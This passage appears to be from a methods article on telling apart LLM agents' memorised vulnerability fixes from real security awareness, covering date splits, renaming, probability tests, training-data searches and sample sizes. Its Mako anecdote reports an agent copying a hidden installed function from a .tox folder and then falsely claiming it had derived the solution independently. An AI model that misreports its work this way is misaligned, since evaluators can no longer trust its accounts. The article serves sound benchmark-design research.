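| Old code, new fix | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| New code, new fix | After the cutoff | After the cutoff |

Comparing the two groups with old code shows the effect of training on the fix and the reports, while comparing the two groups with new fixes shows the effect of training on the flawed code. Testers can often use the project's history or an advisory, which may list the earliest affected release, to find out when the flaw first appeared.

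The group with new code also has a problem, because programmers now write much of their code with AI and a flaw from after the cutoff may have come from a language model. Another model that writes code in similar ways would then tend to produce the same flaw, even without having trained on that code. Dozono and colleagues raise a similar concern about code from 2023 onwards.

Cutoff dates are uncertain. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Dozono and colleagues give October 2024, while De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, give roughly November 2023. The safest approach is to leave out flaws from the months around the stated cutoff and to use only flaws from after the model's release for the newer group, since a model cannot train on a fix that did not yet exist.

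### Two comparisons by date

Luo and colleagues compared how often models repaired flaws published before and after each model's release. They built CVE-Factory, in which AI agents turn public CVE records into working repair tasks, and used it to make a benchmark of 190 tasks called LiveCVEBench. Each task describes the problem in the style of a user's bug report, and the agent must find and fix the flaw. Every model they compared repaired a smaller share of the flaws published after its release, except Claude Sonnet 4.5 when run in the Terminus-2 agent framework.

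The researchers looked through the agents' logs and traced the drop mainly to how well the models knew the projects. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit at step 6.4 on average for flaws from before its release, and at step 10.3 for later ones. GPT-5.1-Codex began editing by step 6 in one older task, but in a newer one it spent 34 steps exploring and ran out of time.

The dates support this explanation. Luo and colleagues collected CVEs from May to December 2025 for the benchmark. Even among those published before a model's release, many probably became public after its training cutoff, so the model could not have memorised their fixes. But the newer flaws may also have been harder, and the researchers think the types of vulnerability are changing. About 10% of the tasks involve AI tools, a category older benchmarks lack.

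Familiarity with a project helps an agent find its way around the code, but not decide which risks to look for. It is different from both fix recall and security awareness, which is the main reason to take old and new tasks from the same projects.

In a 2025 paper at the software-engineering conference ASE, Dozono and colleagues split 100 flaws in open-source Java projects by date. They gave five models the files that each fix later changed and asked which methods (named blocks of code) were vulnerable. A model succeeded if it named at least one method that the fix had changed. GPT-4o found 80% of the flaws with CVE records from before 2023 and 58% of those from 2023 onwards. o3-mini found 73% and 47%. The other three models showed no statistically significant change.

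The researchers call this result inconclusive, and the choice of dates weakens it further. The models' training cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to October 2024, but only one of the 19 newer CVEs dates from 2024. For the two Claude models, which had cutoffs in April and October 2024, at least 18 of the 19 "new" flaws were public before training ended. The comparison therefore separates older flaws from newer ones, but many of the newer ones were not new to the models.

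### Testing on private code

The same study also made a comparison that does not depend on dates, using 35 flaws from Teamscale, a commercial code-quality checker with private source code. Security experts had confirmed each flaw, and none had a public CVE record. Two of the researchers work for CQSE, the company that develops Teamscale.

All five models did worse on the private code. Dozono and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of the flaws that it finds). F1 averaged about 20 percentage points lower on the private code, and precision fell from 56% to 34%.

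Memory would explain this drop, but Teamscale's flaws may simply be harder to find. They all come from one product with 1.7 million lines of code, which is why the researchers present the work as a case study. The mix of flaws also differed, with access-control problems making up 25 of the 35 private flaws and 46 of the 100 public ones. This difference cannot explain the whole drop, because F1 fell by an average of 27 points even among access-control flaws. GPT-4o did slightly better on the private code for injection flaws, though there were only ten of them.

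The study also tested whether models can find flaws, not whether they avoid writing them. Testers could adapt the idea by asking agents to rebuild features from a private codebase that once had confirmed flaws. The agents could not rely on a remembered fix, so a secure solution would be better evidence of security awareness.

### Asking what the model knows

After the coding task, testers should use a separate session to ask what the model knows about each flaw, so that the questions do not alert it to the risk. They need two kinds of question. Asking "What was CVE-2023-29159?" tests whether the model remembers a report. Showing it Starlette's old check with new variable names and asking whether the code is safe tests whether it understands the flaw. TOSSS, in which models choose between two versions of a function, measures something close to that understanding, but its functions keep their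 original names.

The testers can then compare the answers with the code:

| | Writes safe code | Writes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognises the flaw** | Awareness or fix recall | Unused knowledge or lack of skill |
| **Does not recognise the flaw** | Fix recall, a safe habit or luck | No usable knowledge |

Fix recall appears in both cells of the left-hand column because a model can reproduce a fix without being able to explain it. Flaws made public after the training cutoff help separate recall from awareness, because a model that recognises and avoids one cannot be relying on the published fix.

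The newer flaws also help check the cutoff date. If the model can describe a CVE that supposedly became public after its training, either the date is wrong or the model found the answer some other way.

Zhao and colleagues did part of this when they asked an agent to pick likely weaknesses, but the agent chose them before coding, which may have changed the code it wrote.

### Comparing probabilities

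With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, testers can measure a preference without waiting for the model to write anything. They give the model the code that comes before the flaw, then calculate how probable it finds the flawed continuation and the fixed one. A long passage is usually less probable than a short one, because every extra token lowers the total. Testers therefore divide the logarithm of each probability by the number of tokens:

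*d* = log *P*(flawed) ÷ *n*(flawed) − log *P*(fixed) ÷ *n*(fixed)

A positive *d* means that the flawed version is more probable per token.

Adjusting for length matters because many fixes add a check, which makes them longer. Suppose the flawed version has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −5, while the fixed version has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −8. The averages are −0.5 and −0.4, so *d* is −0.1 and the fixed version is more likely per token. But the model is still about 20 times as likely to write the exact flawed text, since e³ is about 20. Testers should report both figures, because the total measures how likely the model is to write each version in full, while the average measures how predictable each version is per token.

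A model's preference for the fixed version could come from memory or from security awareness. If it comes from memory, *d* should move towards zero when the testers rename the variables throughout the code, because the text no longer matches what the model stored. If it comes from awareness, the preference should remain, and the model should also prefer the safe version for flaws made public after its training cutoff.

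This method works best for short changes such as Starlette's. It is much less useful when an agent has to rebuild a whole feature, because there are many ways to write either version.

### Changing how the code looks

Renaming and restructuring code makes it harder for a model to recognise a project, and Compagna has suggested doing this to SusVibes. For Starlette, testers could rename StaticFiles, move the path check into its own function and remove the project's name from the documentation. They could not rename `commonprefix`, because it is part of Python. Once the names in them are updated, all the original functional and security tests should give the same results.

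To build *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing flaws in C and C++ programs, Shen, Li and colleagues put each old flaw back into a newer version of its project by reversing the published fix. They then renamed variables, changed loops and reordered code around the flaw until the original fix no longer fitted, and corrected by hand any change that broke the program.

In one experiment, Shen and colleagues found that many of the models' repairs closely resembled the published ones. They scored how similar each repair was to the published one, ignoring comments and the wording of messages. When models saw only the flawed code and some context, an average of 11% of repairs scored above the threshold for likely memorisation. For agents with access to the whole project, the figure was 25%. They suggest that the extra context helps models recall the published repairs.

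But the agents could also run their code and test their repairs, and better repairs will often resemble the published fix because many flaws have only one or two sensible repairs. Scoring repairs of flaws made public after the training cutoff in the same way would show how much similarity to expect without memory.

An earlier benchmark from the same group, *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025), tested a much smaller change: renaming one local variable in each task. Models had to fill in missing sections of C and C++ code where a vulnerability had once been. Before the renaming, some answers were identical to the original flawed or fixed code. After it, the researchers found no identical answers. This shows that some models had memorised the code, but it doesn't show that renaming removed the effect of memory, because a model might still remember the logic and write it with the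 new name.

In *A.S.E*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 80 altered versions of 40 tasks based on real CVEs by renaming variables and functions, replacing some calls with equivalent ones and reorganising the code. Models did about equally well on the original and altered tasks, and the researchers concluded that leaked answers were not a substantial problem.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. With only 40 original tasks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, and the effects of recalled flaws and recalled fixes could have cancelled each other out. The researchers also measured security by counting warnings from a code scanner, without running attacks. No model scored above 50 out of 100 for security, so the results fit general coding habits at least as well as security awareness.

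### When does a drop after renaming point to memory?

De Koning and colleagues found a clearer effect on ordinary bugs. They gave seven models faulty Java functions to repair, both in their original form and rewritten with natural-sounding new names and equivalent loops and conditions. On Defects4J, the widely used collection of older bugs, every model did 4 to 16 percentage points worse on the rewritten code.

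The researchers also measured how predictable each original file was to four open-weight models. For all four, the drop was largest for the most predictable fifth of the bugs, as we would expect if the models were relying on memory. On GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from 2023, none of the three models they tested had a statistically significant drop.

Both results call for caution. The bugs in GitBug-Java date from January to October 2023, and the models' training cutoffs were in October or around November, so the models could have trained on many of the fixes. Each model also solved only 15 to 37 of the bugs.

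The drop on Defects4J may partly result from how the researchers chose the bugs. They included only those that a model had repaired at least once in ten attempts on the original code. Some of those repairs were lucky, so the average would probably have fallen on a second set of attempts even if the code had not changed. Testers can avoid this by running the original tasks twice, using the first set of results to choose tasks and comparing the second set with results on the altered versions.

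Renaming can also make code harder to understand. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), Le, Pham and colleagues asked models to predict the output of programs. Renaming does not change the output, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. Le and colleagues think names help models retrieve patterns they have memorised. Clear names may also make a program easier to follow.

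According to *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), disguising code sometimes helped models find vulnerabilities, because it removed misleading clues.

The best way to control for these side effects is to alter the newer tasks in the same way as the older ones. Suppose renaming raises the reproduction rate (the share of working solutions that have the original flaw) from 60% to 75% for older flaws and from 70% to 75% for newer ones. The 5-point rise for newer flaws is probably due to harder code. The other 10 points of the 15-point rise for older flaws are better evidence that the model had been recalling fixes. The new names should also be as clear as the old ones.

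### Searching the training data

A few model developers publish their training data, so researchers can check whether it contains the flawed code, the fix and the advisory, and count the copies of each. When researchers compare these counts with the code the model writes, they should allow for how common the general pattern is, because models also write common patterns without having memorized the specific flawed code.

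A search of the training data for the exact text of a fix can miss it, because some developers use a model to rewrite code before training on it. The data may then include the logic of the fix in different words.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* reports an approximate version of the counterfactual test, which compares a model that trained on a passage with one that did not. The researchers used saved copies of four open models from before and after a late stage of training. They gave both copies the start of a function from that stage's training data and asked them to complete it. A coding agent then ran the completed functions on about ten different inputs to see whether they behaved like the original function.

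For 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, the later copy wrote code that behaved like the original but looked different, and the earlier copy did not. Comparing text would have missed more than 90% of the functions that the behavioural test identified. Some of the difference between the copies could come from general improvement during the extra training. Still, the results show that a model can remember what code does without repeating its text, so renaming may not remove the effect of memory.

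Security researchers could use the same design for a known flaw. They would choose a fix that appears only in the later stage of training and ask both copies of the model to write the feature. They would then attack the code. If only the later copy wrote safe code, and it had not improved on comparable flaws with no fix in that stage, memory of the fix would be the likely reason.

When the training data is secret, researchers can only estimate whether it included a particular file. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) describes adding unused variables, code that never runs and new names, then measuring how much the model's predictions change. *SrDetection* (2026) compares a model's behaviour on the original code and on renamed versions, and one form doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. Even a correct estimate would show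 only whether the model had trained on the file, not whether the file affected its answer.

### Cleaning the workspace and repeating runs

An agent that can look up the fix does not need memory or security awareness, so testers should remove the project's history, block internet access and search the whole machine for other copies of the project.

Compagna found an easily overlooked copy of the missing function in a task from Mako, a Python library for filling in templates. The workspace had a hidden folder called `.tox`, which Python programmers use for running tests, and it contained an installed version of Mako with the function intact. Claude Opus 4.8 found this version and copied the function character for character, including a comment with the number of an old bug report. The agent then wrote that the copy confirmed a solution it had worked out independently, but its log contained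 no earlier attempt.

Removing such copies rules out retrieval but does not separate memory from awareness. Repeated runs can help, because an agent that recalls a fix will tend to reproduce the same distinctive details each time, while an agent that understands the risk is more likely to vary how it writes the defence. This works poorly for short fixes, which leave little room for variation.

### Faulty security tests

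A weak security test can make a superficial repair look like awareness. In their work on PatchBench, Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler used the wrong number when deciding how to store a function's arguments, which later caused a crash in another part of the program. An agent added a check where the crash occurred but left the wrong number in place. This blocked the original attack but not similar ones.

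In PatchBench, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex stopped the original attack in 97.2% of tasks, but its success rate was only 59.2% when the researchers also tried related attacks and checked that the program still worked. Across 11 agents, the success rate was on average 1.83 times as high when only the original attack was tested as it was with the fuller checks.

Published fixes can be incomplete too. Luo and colleagues found that the expert fix for CVE-2021-21384 blocked an attack using Unix-style paths but not one using Windows-style paths. A test based only on that fix would accept a memorised copy of it, whereas a test that also covered Windows-style paths would reject the copy and might accept a fix that a model had reached by reasoning more carefully about the risk.

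If faulty tests are equally common among the older and newer tasks, they will mostly make a real difference harder to see. But if experts checked one group by hand and software generated the other, faulty tests could be more common in one group, which can create a false difference. The same people should therefore prepare both groups and check the tests without knowing which group each task belongs to.

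### How many tasks does a test need?

Most existing benchmarks are too small to detect a moderate effect. Suppose an agent produces 100 working solutions for older flaws and 100 for newer ones, and rebuilds the flaw in 65% of the older group and 75% of the newer group. The standard error of the 10-point difference is:

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.064

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 12.6 percentage points, on either side of the measured difference. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 22.6 points in one direction to 2.6 points in the other, so the test cannot show that exposure had any effect.

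To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference, each group would need about 325 solutions:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 325

The required sample size counts only working solutions, so if the agent completes 80% of the tasks, the testers need just over 400 tasks in each group. They may need more if many tasks come from the same few projects, because an agent's results within one project are likely to be similar.

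Running each task several times makes the result for that task more reliable, but it does not replace additional tasks. Ten runs of 100 tasks give much less information than one run of 1,000 tasks, because an agent often gets the same result each time it repeats a task.

Comparing original and renamed versions requires fewer tasks, since each task serves as its own comparison. Suppose renaming 100 tasks adds the flaw to 15 solutions that were safe and removes it from 5 that had it. The reproduction rate again rises by 10 points, but the interval is now about ±8.5 points, so the rise is statistically significant. It is harder to show that the rise is larger for older flaws than for newer ones, because with 100 tasks in each group and a similar number of changes, the interval for the difference between the two rises would be about ±12 points.

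Building enough tasks takes a lot of time. Luo and colleagues cite estimates of 5 to 24 hours for an expert to reproduce one CVE by hand, so 650 tasks would take at least 3,250 hours. CVE-Factory averages 48 minutes per CVE, but people still have to check the results. When Luo and colleagues reviewed 499 tasks it had reported as successful, they rejected 187, most often because the agents had built an imitation of the vulnerable program instead of using the real one.
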